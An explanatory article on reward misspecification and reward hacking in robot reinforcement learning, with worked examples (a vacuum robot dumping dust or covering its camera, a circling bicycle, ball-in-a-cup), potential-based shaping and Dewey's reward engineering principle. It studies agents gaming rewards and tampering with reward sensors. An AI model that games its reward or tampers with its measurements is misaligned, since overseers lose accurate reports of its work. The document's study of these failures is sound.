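# Reward misspecification and reward hacking in robot reinforcement learning, and why general autonomous agents make reward design harder

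## How a robot learns from a reward, and how the reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, grasp objects and navigate, often in simulation and sometimes on the robot itself. The designers choose a scoring rule that approximates what they want the robot to do. A mismatch between the rule and this intended goal is called reward misspecification. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly under the rule but fails to achieve the intended goal, as when a boat in a video game circled for points instead of finishing its race.

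Robot builders have run into this problem since the 1990s. In 2014 a stronger claim appeared, that reward design becomes both more important and more difficult as agents become more general and more autonomous. Testing that claim requires some terms, most of which can be illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner.

### One robot, one hundred steps

Suppose, for example, that a robot is cleaning a room with ten units of dust on the floor. At each time step, the state consists of where the robot is, where the remaining dust is and how full the bag is. The robot takes an action, such as driving forward, sucking up dust or emptying the bag, and a new state follows. The reward function then gives a number, which can depend on the old state, the action and the new state. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on teaching real robots from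 a few demonstrations, formulates object handling in the same terms.

An attempt, or episode, lasts 100 steps. The return is the total reward over the attempt, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, while at γ = 0.99 a reward that arrives 69 steps later counts for about half. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

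The robot starts with a more or less random policy and makes many attempts. In one common family of methods, the training algorithm makes actions that led to above-average returns more likely in later attempts. If the designers want a clean floor, they have to express that through the reward, because the algorithm has no other information about their goal.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

The obvious reward would be 1 if the floor is clean at the end and 0 if it isn't. For decent reasons, designers often replace it with a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended goal.

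A reward can be wrong because the intended goal is hard to measure. In their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) considered an early version of the vacuum robot and proposed judging it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again, and explained that the measure is appealing because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the same difficulty for an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers might care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. That inspection would take too long to repeat for every training attempt, so the robot learns from something quicker to check, such as whether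 any dirt is visible.

The other reason is that a sparse reward, which is given only for success, can be very hard to learn from. Suppose a floor has ten units of dust, and an untrained vacuum robot has a 50% chance of picking up each one, independently, during an attempt. Then about one attempt in 1,024 ends with a clean floor. All the others get a reward of zero, even those in which the robot picked up nine units, so the reward doesn't distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones.

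How much this matters depends on how often the robot succeeds before training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a clear example, though from models that generate video rather than from robots. With a yes-or-no reward, success at mazes rose from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a flat penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 on arrival, it learned more slowly than with step-by-step guidance but ended up performing just as well. So a sparse reward may only slow learning, provided that the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. Many recent robot systems rely on sparse rewards alone, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation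 Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), while other groups write denser rewards by hand or learn them from demonstrations.

Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is reward shaping. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) has a good specimen, for a gripper that must find an object buried in loose grains and lift it out. Retrieving the object earns 800. At each step the gripper also earns

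20 × (1/(dₜ + 0.1) − 1/(dₜ₋₁ + 0.1)),

where dₜ is its current distance from the object and dₜ₋₁ the distance one step before. Moving closer gives a positive number and moving away a negative one. If one adds these up over an attempt without discounting, everything cancels except the first and last distances. The gripper therefore gains nothing by backing off and approaching again, and the whole approach can never be worth more than 200, well short of the 800 for finishing. Not every proxy has such tidy arithmetic.

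### Paying for dust

Under the textbook's measure, the vacuum robot gets +1 for each unit of dust it collects. A pickup takes two steps, and emptying the bag onto the floor takes one.

A robot that cleans the floor once needs 20 steps to pick up the ten units, earns 10, and has nothing to do for the remaining 80. If it instead tips out the bag and starts again each time it finishes, it earns 10 in every cycle of 21 steps. Four full cycles take 84 steps and earn 40. The last 16 steps allow eight more pickups, for a total of 48, with two units still on the floor when time runs out. No other plan earns more, so the policy with the highest possible return is one that no owner would want.

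Discounting future rewards doesn't fix the problem. Both robots do the same thing for the first 20 steps, and after that the dumping robot only adds to its return, so dumping earns more at any γ above zero. At γ = 0.99, the dumping robot's return is about 30 and the other robot's is about 9. At γ = 0.5, the extra return is less than a millionth of a unit, so a robot that short-sighted might never learn to dump, but it would also be poor at anything that takes planning.

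The natural fix is to base the reward on the state of the floor instead of on collecting dust. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each unit of dust on the floor after each step. Cleaning without dumping now scores −100, because ten units remain after the first step, nine after the second and third, and so on down to none after the twentieth. Dumping scores −536, because the robot has to collect the dust again each time it empties the bag and loses points while that dust is on the floor. Doing nothing scores −1,000.

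But if the robot's own camera counts the dust, the robot can score a perfect 0 by covering the lens on the first step, because the count will be zero from then on.

| Behaviour over 100 steps | +1 per unit collected | −1 per unit on the floor, true count | −1 per unit on the floor, camera's count | Dust left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 10 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Clean, dump, clean again | 48 | −536 | −536 | 2 |
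| Do nothing | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 10 |
| Cover the camera, then do nothing | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

The amount of dust collected is a good sign of a clean floor as long as robots collect each unit once, but it stops being one when a robot trains to maximise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, an office robot that cleans more will ordinarily use more bleach, but a robot rewarded for bleach consumption can pour the bleach down the drain. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a formal definition, under which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

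Some real rewards resemble the dust reward but seem to avoid its problem. In *Mash, Spread, Slice!* (2025), a robot learns to transform objects, and at each step it earns reward for the area it has newly transformed. Like the dust reward, this gives the robot more reward for each unit of work. It probably avoids the problem because a sliced object does not become whole again, so the robot can't undo the work and repeat it for more reward.

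### Rule, measurement, simulator

The dumping robot and the robot with the covered camera both score well in a dirty room, but the faults that allow this are different and need different repairs.

The dumping robot's reward rule is wrong. A perfect dust counter would not help, because the robot really does collect 48 units, so somebody has to rewrite the reward. The rewritten reward is still a proxy. It leaves out noise and electricity use, which Russell and Norvig suggested adding to their measure, and the vase that a robot in a hurry may knock over, an example from Amodei and colleagues.

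In the covered-camera example, the reward rule may be fine, but the measurement is wrong. Reward tampering is when a robot changes the sensor, code or person that produces its reward. A measurement can also be wrong when the robot leaves the sensor alone. If the robot dragged a rug over the dust, a working camera would show a clean floor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task as an example of reward hacking, and advises engineers to log the real task results separately from the training reward. For the vacuum robot, that could mean having a person check the floor.

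The simulator can also be wrong. Suppose the rule is right and the simulated dust count is exact, but a bug lets dust pass through the wall when the robot pushes it. Pushing takes one step per unit and a pickup takes two, so the simulated robot clears the room in ten steps and scores −45, which is better than it would score by picking the dust up. In a real room, the dust piles up against the skirting board and the same policy scores −1,000. The simulator's physics needs to be fixed, but the reward can stay as it is. Some definitions of misspecification are broader, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes bugs in the training environment.

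Simulators are still far from exact, at least when they start from photographs. In *Support2Sim*, Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 50 indoor scenes from single images and ran each for ten simulated seconds under gravity. With one existing method, objects slid and toppled, and their overlap with their outlines in the photograph fell from 70.2 to 20.9 per cent. The researchers' own method lost less than one percentage point, although it started lower, at 52.6 per cent. They describe a ladle lying across two bowls with a small gap under one end, which makes it rotate as it settles, so the handle has moved before the robot reaches for it. Chopra and colleagues did not study reward hacking, but they point out that such shifts make it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the policy, and the same is true of a success.

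### Hacking, failing, and learning the wrong goal

A robot that leaves the floor dirty may have failed to learn the task rather than hacked its reward. A vacuum robot that spends 100 steps bumping into a chair leg scores −1,000 under the repaired reward, and that low score is accurate. More training or a better algorithm might fix the problem. In reward hacking, the score is high even though the floor is dirty, and more training tends to make the robot better at earning reward without cleaning.

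A robot can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct throughout training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Suppose the dust happened to lie under the window in every training room. The robot might learn to find dust or to drive towards the light, and it would earn the same reward either way. In a room with the dust under the table, a robot that learned to drive towards the light may vacuum a clean patch of carpet by the window.

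Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earned 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. These agents still missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

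Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by asking whether the recorded behaviour is more probable if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward or from a mechanism pursuing none. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization when it is more probable under the first explanation but earns low reward in the new situation. They could compute this directly only in a small grid world. The score is usually enough to tell goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, because a hacking robot collects plenty of the reward its designers wrote, while the agent that runs past the coin collects very little. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise restrict the term to systems that received correct feedback in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one robot, since designers can write a flawed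 reward and the robot can then generalise badly from it.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

People often run these three words together as "more advanced", which makes the 2014 claim impossible to test.

Capability is how well an agent maximises whatever reward it receives. Under the dust-collecting reward, a robot that finds the dumping routine and earns 48 is more capable than one that earns 10, even though its owner would hardly call it that. Generality is the range of tasks and situations in which an agent can act competently. A chess program that can beat every human player may have almost no generality. Autonomy is how long and how widely an agent acts without a person checking it. A cheap vacuum cleaner left running in an empty house for two weeks has a good deal of autonomy but little capability or generality.

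Older texts may use "autonomous" in a different sense. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than built-in knowledge, determines its behaviour. They mention but do not adopt a looser sense, "not under the immediate control of a human", which is closer to the one that matters for reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues use this looser sense when they list growing autonomy as a trend that could make accidents worse, separately from the growing complexity of agents and their environments.

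The vacuum robot shows why it helps to distinguish them. In an attempt of 22 steps or fewer, dumping gains nothing, however capable the robot is, and it first earns an extra unit of reward at step 23. A person who checked at step 20 would see a clean floor and a score of 10, whether the robot was about to stop or about to dump out its bag.

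## 1994 to 2013: hand-written rewards for early learning robots

The learning robots of the 1990s worked on one task at a time, usually with a researcher standing by. Their designers still worried more about a robot learning nothing in the time available than about loopholes in the reward.

Sparse rewards were the natural ones to write because, as Smart and Kaelbling (2002) observed, rewards for robots often correspond to physical events. A designer can give a mobile robot +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle, which is easier than working out which movement should follow each sensor reading. But a physical robot can't make a million attempts overnight, and it may make most of its attempts without ever reaching the goal.

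In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) put more of the designer's knowledge into the reward to speed up learning. Mataric's thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, paired such rewards with a small set of ready-made behaviours, so that a robot only had to learn which one to select.

*Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) summarised the main experiment. Four wheeled robots with grippers had to collect pucks and bring them home. Each robot could avoid, disperse, search, go home or rest, choosing among these by four yes-or-no conditions: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether an intruder was near, and whether it was night. That makes 16 situations and five behaviours, or 80 combinations, which in theory is easy to learn. In practice, with noisy sensors and four robots sharing the floor, the robots could not explore the combinations quickly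 or evenly.

Mataric rewarded several goals separately instead of only the final delivery, and added "progress estimators", functions that give positive or negative reinforcement according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. A robot carrying a puck might, for example, gain a little reward for each step closer to home and lose a little for each step away. These signals make the robot less sensitive to occasional errors and less likely to be rewarded by luck, as when it does something inappropriate and the puck ends up at home anyway.

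Over twenty trials, Mataric compared the full scheme with one that had several goals but no progress estimators, and with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state. The Q-learning robots earned reward only for dropping a puck at home. Mataric already knew the correct policy and scored each method by the percentage of it that the robots learned. An estimator that taught the wrong thing would therefore have lowered the score, a safeguard that harder tasks don't allow. Mataric concluded that the added knowledge made learning possible in complex, changing surroundings and would speed it up in any domain.

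### The circling bicycle

Mataric's progress estimators could be negative as well as positive, which matters because an agent rewarded only for progress can profit from going back and forth. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

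Suppose, for simplicity, that the bicycle receives a reward of +1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle 5 metres wide, far from the goal, it gets about 5 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. It therefore gains a reward of about 5 per lap and can keep circling indefinitely.

If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once. Circling earns as much after 200 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, and more after that. A bonus for arriving only delays the point at which circling earns more, by about 3.1 kilometres for every 1,000 points of bonus. Bigger circles earn more per lap but the same per metre.

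If the bicycle gets −1 for each metre it moves away from the goal, every lap gives a total reward of 0. Its total reward then equals its net progress toward the goal, which is at most 1,000.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer-playing agent with a similar flaw. It received extra reward for touching the ball and learned to stay beside it, touching it repeatedly. Goals are the natural thing to reward, but they are rare, and the accumulated reward for touches can outweigh them, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). If a goal is worth 10 points and a touch is worth 1, a player that taps the ball twice a second collects 120 points a minute, as much as for twelve goals. The equivalent of penalizing retreat is to give 1 point for gaining possession and subtract 1 for losing it, so that repeated taps earn nothing.

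The Brown slides describe a version of the bicycle task with an extra reward for balancing. This reward can also add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, and the best policy may be to ride in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. Penalizing movement away from the goal would not help, because the balancing reward does not depend on direction.

### The shaping theorem

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs of this kind to one missing property, and proved that an added reward with that property leaves the best policy unchanged. The added reward must have the form

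F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ is the discount factor. Φ, called the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The name suggests height on a hill: climbing earns something, but coming back down costs the same amount, so a round trip gains nothing.

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, F is then +1 for each metre the bicycle moves towards the goal and −1 for each metre it moves away, which is the repaired reward above.

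To see why the theorem holds, add up everything the agent receives. A reinforcement learning textbook from the University of Queensland writes the return with shaping as the discounted sum of r + F, where r is the original reward. The original rewards contribute the original return. Over T steps from a starting state s₀, the F terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

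The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Everything in the middle cancels, as in a folding telescope, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the attempt never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the attempt ends, the designer can set the end state's potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and near-optimal policies stay just as close to it. This also holds when chance affects the outcome, because the terms cancel on every possible path and therefore in the average.

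Klassen gives a different proof, based on the values of individual actions. Shaping lowers the expected return of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best. For the undiscounted case, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state. Otherwise an agent could loop forever, and the sum would have no last term.

One of Klassen's examples is small enough to check by hand. A bicycle stands on the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move costs 1, except that the move into the goal earns 100. A designer who wants to speed up learning adds 3 for each forward move between the four positions. Alternatively, the designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well, so that moving back costs an extra 3. These are the returns without discounting:

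| Route to the goal | Original reward | +3 for forward moves only | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then straight there | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps forward and back, then straight there | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the one-sided bonus, making one more round trip before arriving always increases the total reward. The potential-based reward adds 9 to every route's total, so the ranking of the routes stays the same.

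Leaving γ out of the formula reopens a small loophole. If the bicycle earns +5 on one step and −5 on the next, with γ = 0.99, the penalty is discounted to −4.95, so the round trip is worth 0.05 instead of 0.

Attempts that run out of time also need care. The reward for the digging gripper has the theorem's form without discounting, and its potential is 20/(d + 0.1) at distance d from the object. But a gripper that is close to the object when time runs out keeps the reward it earned for approaching, so the extra reward is not the same for every policy. The much larger reward for retrieving the object protects the design from this problem.

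Since any potential is safe, the designer can choose one that speeds up learning. In Klassen's account, the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, because every state then has a shaped value of zero and little remains to learn. The designer doesn't know these values in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. Ng and colleagues tried one in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with a probability of at least 80 per cent. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 16 steps away had a potential of −20. They also tried half that potential, and a version for mazes in which the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order.

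This form of added reward is sufficient, and it is also necessary if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, because any other added reward could mislead the agent in some environment. A designer who knows more about the task has a wider choice of added rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterised the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

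Potential-based shaping cannot repair a wrong base reward, because the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under that reward. The vacuum robot rewarded for each unit of dust earned 48 by dumping out its bag and 10 by cleaning once. With any potential-based reward added, dumping still earns 38 more than cleaning, provided the potential is zero at the end. A potential that rises as the robot nears dust might even make the problem worse in practice, because a robot that learns to find dust faster could discover the dumping routine sooner.

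### The curse of goal specification

Rewards for physical robots were often difficult to write. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a 2013 survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, listed four "curses" that make learning on robots hard. Three concern the number of possible states and actions, the cost of real-world attempts and the errors in simulators. The fourth is goal specification, which they considered often underestimated. They wrote that defining a reward is usually far simpler than spelling out the behaviour itself, but can still be surprisingly hard to do well.

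Some of the difficulty comes from sparse rewards. A table tennis robot that earns reward only for winning matches may never win one in its working life. A designer can add intermediate rewards, but must weigh them against other concerns, since hitting the ball very hard may score well but damage the arm. Designers may also penalise rapid changes of action, because these produce vibrations that simple models of the robot don't capture. Tuning such rewards was still often the main challenge in humanoid walking when Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*.

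Kober and colleagues called reinforcement learning algorithms "notorious for exploiting the reward function". Their example is ball paddling, in which a robot arm keeps a ball bouncing on a racket. If part of the reward depends on how close the ball gets to a desired highest point, the robot can earn it by lifting the racket with the ball resting on it. They describe many such solutions as locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the movement earns more reward, so the robot would have to accept less reward for a while before it could discover bouncing.

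Even a designer who knows exactly what to reward may be unable to express it in terms the robot's software can use. The designers of Crusher, a driverless off-road vehicle, wanted it to save time and avoid risk. Its long-range planner treated the vehicle as a very simple machine moving over a fine grid, with a cost for each square. The planner did not represent risk in the ordinary sense, so the designers had to translate sensor data about each square into a cost. According to Kober and colleagues, the resulting behaviour looked remarkably human and seemed to respect both priorities.

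### Ball-in-a-cup

The survey's case study is a children's game played with a small cup and a ball that hangs from it on a 40-centimetre string. The player swings the ball up and tries to catch it in the cup. Jens Kober and Jan Peters fixed the cup to a robot arm with seven joints and used reinforcement learning to teach the arm the game.

Kober and Peters based the reward solely on the smallest distance between the ball and the cup during the attempt. The obvious reward, 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, would not have reflected how close a miss came. The robot learned to hit the cup with the ball from below or from the side. These movements were easier than a catch and earned comparatively high rewards because they brought the ball very close to the cup.

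The distance was measuring the wrong thing, because a ball can enter the cup only from above. Kober and Peters wrote this into a new reward. Let t_c be the moment when the ball passes the level of the rim on its way down. At that moment the robot earns

r(t_c) = exp(−α(x_c − x_b)² − α(y_c − y_b)²),

and at every other moment it earns 0. Here (x_c, y_c) is the horizontal position of the cup, (x_b, y_b) is that of the ball, and α is 100. If the positions are in metres, a ball coming down in the exact centre earns 1. One that is 5 centimetres off earns 0.78, one that is 10 centimetres off earns 0.37, and at 20 centimetres only 0.02 is left. A ball that strikes the cup from below without ever rising above the rim earns nothing.

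Closing the loophole brought back the older problem, because an untrained arm would rarely get the ball above the rim and nearly all its attempts would earn zero. Kober and Peters got around this by having a person guide the arm through the game by hand while the robot recorded the motion. When the robot replayed the recording, the ball missed the cup by several centimetres but rose above the rim, so the robot could then learn from the reward.

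In five runs of about an hour each, the robot made its first catch after 42 to 45 attempts and caught the ball regularly after 70 to 80. In every run, its policy had converged to the maximum by 100 attempts. The cameras tracking the ball sometimes lost it, so someone had to correct the reward by hand. Someone also had to reset the ball after each attempt, because the string often tangled after a failure. Since a person watched every attempt, they would soon have noticed if the robot was being rewarded for knocking the cup from below instead of catching the ball.

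The shaping theorem would not have prevented the first version from failing, because it covers only rewards added to a correct one, and the smallest-distance reward was the whole reward. Kober and Peters could in principle have kept the plain reward for a catch and added a potential-based term. But because the sum telescopes, such a term adds the same total to every complete attempt from the same starting position, so it helps methods that learn from individual steps but not those that compare only totals.

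Kober and colleagues also describe how Nemec and colleagues relied less on the reward by splitting the same game into a swing-up and a catch. The robot learned only the swing-up, and a fixed program made the catch by predicting the ball's flight. After 220 to 300 simulated attempts, the robot needed 40 to 90 real ones to adapt.

### When the best reward is not the designer's own

So far, a difference between the reward and the designer's goal has looked like a cost, accepted for the sake of faster learning. Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg argued that the difference can be an improvement. They separated two things that most work treats as one: the designer's objective, which scores what the agent ends up doing, and the reward that the agent itself maximises. The optimal reward problem is to choose the second so as to do best on the first:

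R* = argmax over R of E[U(h) | the agent maximises R].

Here h is the whole history, U(h) is the designer's score for it, and E is the average over chance and over the environments the agent might face. If the agent has unlimited foresight and knowledge, no reward works better than the designer's own objective. A limited agent may score higher on that objective when given a different reward.

Suppose a vacuum robot stands in a corridor with a crumb worth 1 point one step to its left and a pile of dust worth 10 points five steps to its right. The robot can take eight steps. The best plan is to fetch the crumb and then go to the pile, which takes seven steps and scores 11. But the robot plans only three steps ahead, and it stands still when it can gain no reward within that range. If its reward is the designer's own points, it takes the crumb and then stops with a score of 1, because the pile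 is now six steps away, beyond its planning range.

Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.4 points for each step towards the pile and a penalty of 0.4 for each step away. Among the robot's three-step plans, going left for the crumb and then two steps back to the right is worth 1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4, while going straight to the right is worth 1.2. So the robot fetches the crumb first, then follows the added reward until the pile comes within range, and scores the full 11 on the designer's count. If the reward and penalty are 1 point per step, going straight to the right is worth 3 and the plan with the crumb only 2, so the robot skips the crumb and scores 10.

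The pull is a potential-based reward, so a robot that could plan all eight steps would score 11 with any of these settings. It matters to the short-sighted robot because that robot's sum stops after three steps and keeps the leftover term Φ(s₃). In effect, this term serves as an estimate of how promising the robot's position is when its planning stops.

Designers can search for such a reward automatically by trying one, letting the limited agent act on it, scoring the result by the real objective, and adjusting the reward. Kober and colleagues cite work by Sorg and others (2010) and by Zucker and Bagnell (2012) that obtained complex behaviour by tuning the reward of a simple planning problem in this way. Zucker and Bagnell used it on robotic marble mazes, and the rewards they found also worked on mazes of different design and complexity.

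A reward found by such a search fits a particular agent, including its limitations. If a faster computer later lets the robot plan thirty steps ahead instead of three, a potential-based shaping reward will do no harm as long as the full plan fits within those thirty steps. A reward found by trial and error may not be potential-based, in which case the designer has to check it again.

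## 2014 to 2016: the argument that general, autonomous agents make reward design harder

When Kober and Peters saw their robot arm knocking the cup from below, they rewrote the reward and tried again. They could do this because the robot had a single task and a person beside it. Dewey (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, considered what happens as agents move away from those conditions. The principle is that as systems based on reinforcement learning become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. The paper appeared in AAAI's *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement* (2014), a collection from a three-day symposium at Stanford University. (AAAI is the main American association for AI research.)

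Reward design can become more important without becoming more difficult. When a robot that once pushed pucks around a laboratory starts handling hot pans, its reward may be no harder to write, but a mistake in it can do more harm. Conversely, a reward for a video game may be very hard to get right even though mistakes in it may do no harm. The principle is also stated in terms of generality and autonomy, not capability, although several of the arguments for it also depend on the agent being capable.

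Two years later, Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of reward hacking:

| Source | How it produces reward hacking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The agent's sensors show only part of what matters | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| Complicated systems | More code and more strategies leave more room for an exploitable fault | A player can, in principle, run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario |
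| Abstract rewards | A trained model has to judge a concept, and such models make strange errors | An agent finds an input that the model scores far too highly |
| Goodhart's law | A measure stops tracking the goal under strong optimisation | A cleaning robot pours bleach down the drain |
| Feedback loops | Part of the score reinforces itself | Popular advertisements get larger type, which makes them more popular |
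| Environmental embedding | Some physical device has to compute the reward | A game-playing agent alters the sensor that counts the score |

Amodei and colleagues believed that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. They granted that it might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers might correct it there without much harm.

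The list alone doesn't establish Dewey's principle, because the advertising system in the fifth row has only one narrow task and its score still goes wrong. Establishing the principle also requires premises about what changes when an agent can do more things, in more places, with fewer checks. These premises are independent of one another, and some are much stronger than others.

### More actions, more ways to score

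An agent with more available actions has more ways to earn a high score, including bad ones, but this alone does not show that having more actions is dangerous.

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The first has a proxy reward of 5 and a true value of 5, and the second has 8 and 8. The agent picks the second, and everyone is happy. Then the robot gets a new gripper, which makes a third policy possible:

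| Third policy (proxy, true) | Policy the agent picks | True value of that policy | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 |
| (12, −20) | (12, −20) | −20 | 8 |
| (12, 12) | (12, 12) | 12 | 12 |
| (7, 20) | (8, 8) | 8 | 20 |

The best available proxy score can never fall when the choice widens, because the old policies are still there. If A is a set of policies, B is a larger set that contains A, and P is the proxy return, then

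max over B of P ≥ max over A of P.

The same does not hold for the true value of the policy the agent picks, which the new gripper may ruin or improve. In the last row the outcome stays the same, but the reward has become worse in one sense, because the agent now passes over a policy worth 20. A reward that was perfect for the old robot leads to a loss of 12 with the new one.

So giving the robot more policies to choose from does harm only if one of the new policies scores above 8 on the proxy but is worth less than 8. The chance of this depends on how high bad policies can score compared with good ones. Suppose one in every 1,000 new policies is a hack, and hacks have the same spread of proxy scores as other policies. Then the top scorer among the new policies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a hack, whether the robot has gained a hundred policies or a million.

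The result changes if the intended behaviour has a maximum reward and hacks can exceed it. The dust-collecting robot could earn at most 10 by cleaning but 48 by dumping. A single hack like that among the new policies is enough to make the highest-reward policy a hack. If each of n new policies independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a hack, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for 100 new policies, 63 per cent for 1,000, and over 99.99 per cent for 10,000.

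Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward, which can sometimes remove the advantage. A cap of 10 on the total reward for an attempt would leave the robot with nothing to gain from dumping. A cap on the reward for each step would not work, because dumping never earns more in one step than cleaning does. No cap helps against a robot that closes its eyes, because its reward never exceeds a perfect score.

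Amodei and colleagues argue that, just as longer programs contain more bugs, a more complex agent with more available strategies is more likely to have some workable hack of its reward. It is plausible that such a hack is more likely to exist, but the agent also needs the capability to find it. Researchers first measured the effect of capability directly in 2022. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes of a household robot: "The more the robot *can* do, the more it has to be constrained." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* likewise concludes that preventing reward hacking in practice requires restricting either the available policies or the optimisation, unless one stops optimising a reward altogether.

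### Work without a simple test of success

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that most of the work people want machines to do, from answering emails to running a business, has no built-in measure of success like winning in chess or the score in an Atari game. For robots, Michael Cohen's article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, gives the example of tending a botanical garden. A practitioner might not take a request to train a robot for that job seriously.

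A general agent would also need many such rewards. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) observes that researchers usually write a program that turns the agent's observations and actions into a reward. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone has to do this before an agent can enter each new environment. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) notes that defining a reward assumes there is a single best behaviour to learn, which is a problem when several parties have different goals or people disagree about what good behaviour is.

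Even for a simple job, a complete description of success includes many things nobody would think to mention. Amodei and colleagues remark that a designer who wants a robot to move a box across a room can penalise it for knocking over a vase, but can't list every other disruption, such as shorting a socket or scraping a wall. The designer wants something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense".

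A designer might try to cover all of these at once by penalising any change to the room. The simplest version subtracts the distance between the current state and the starting state from the reward. A robot with that penalty would also resist changes it didn't cause, and might try to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box above someone's foot. The size of the penalty may also depend on how the software describes the room, since it could describe a spinning fan as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

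This research also gives a reason to doubt the principle. Amodei and colleagues point out that side effects are more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example. If designers could learn a good penalty for side effects from many tasks, they could reuse it, and each new task would take less work than the last, even though a more general robot would take more work in total.

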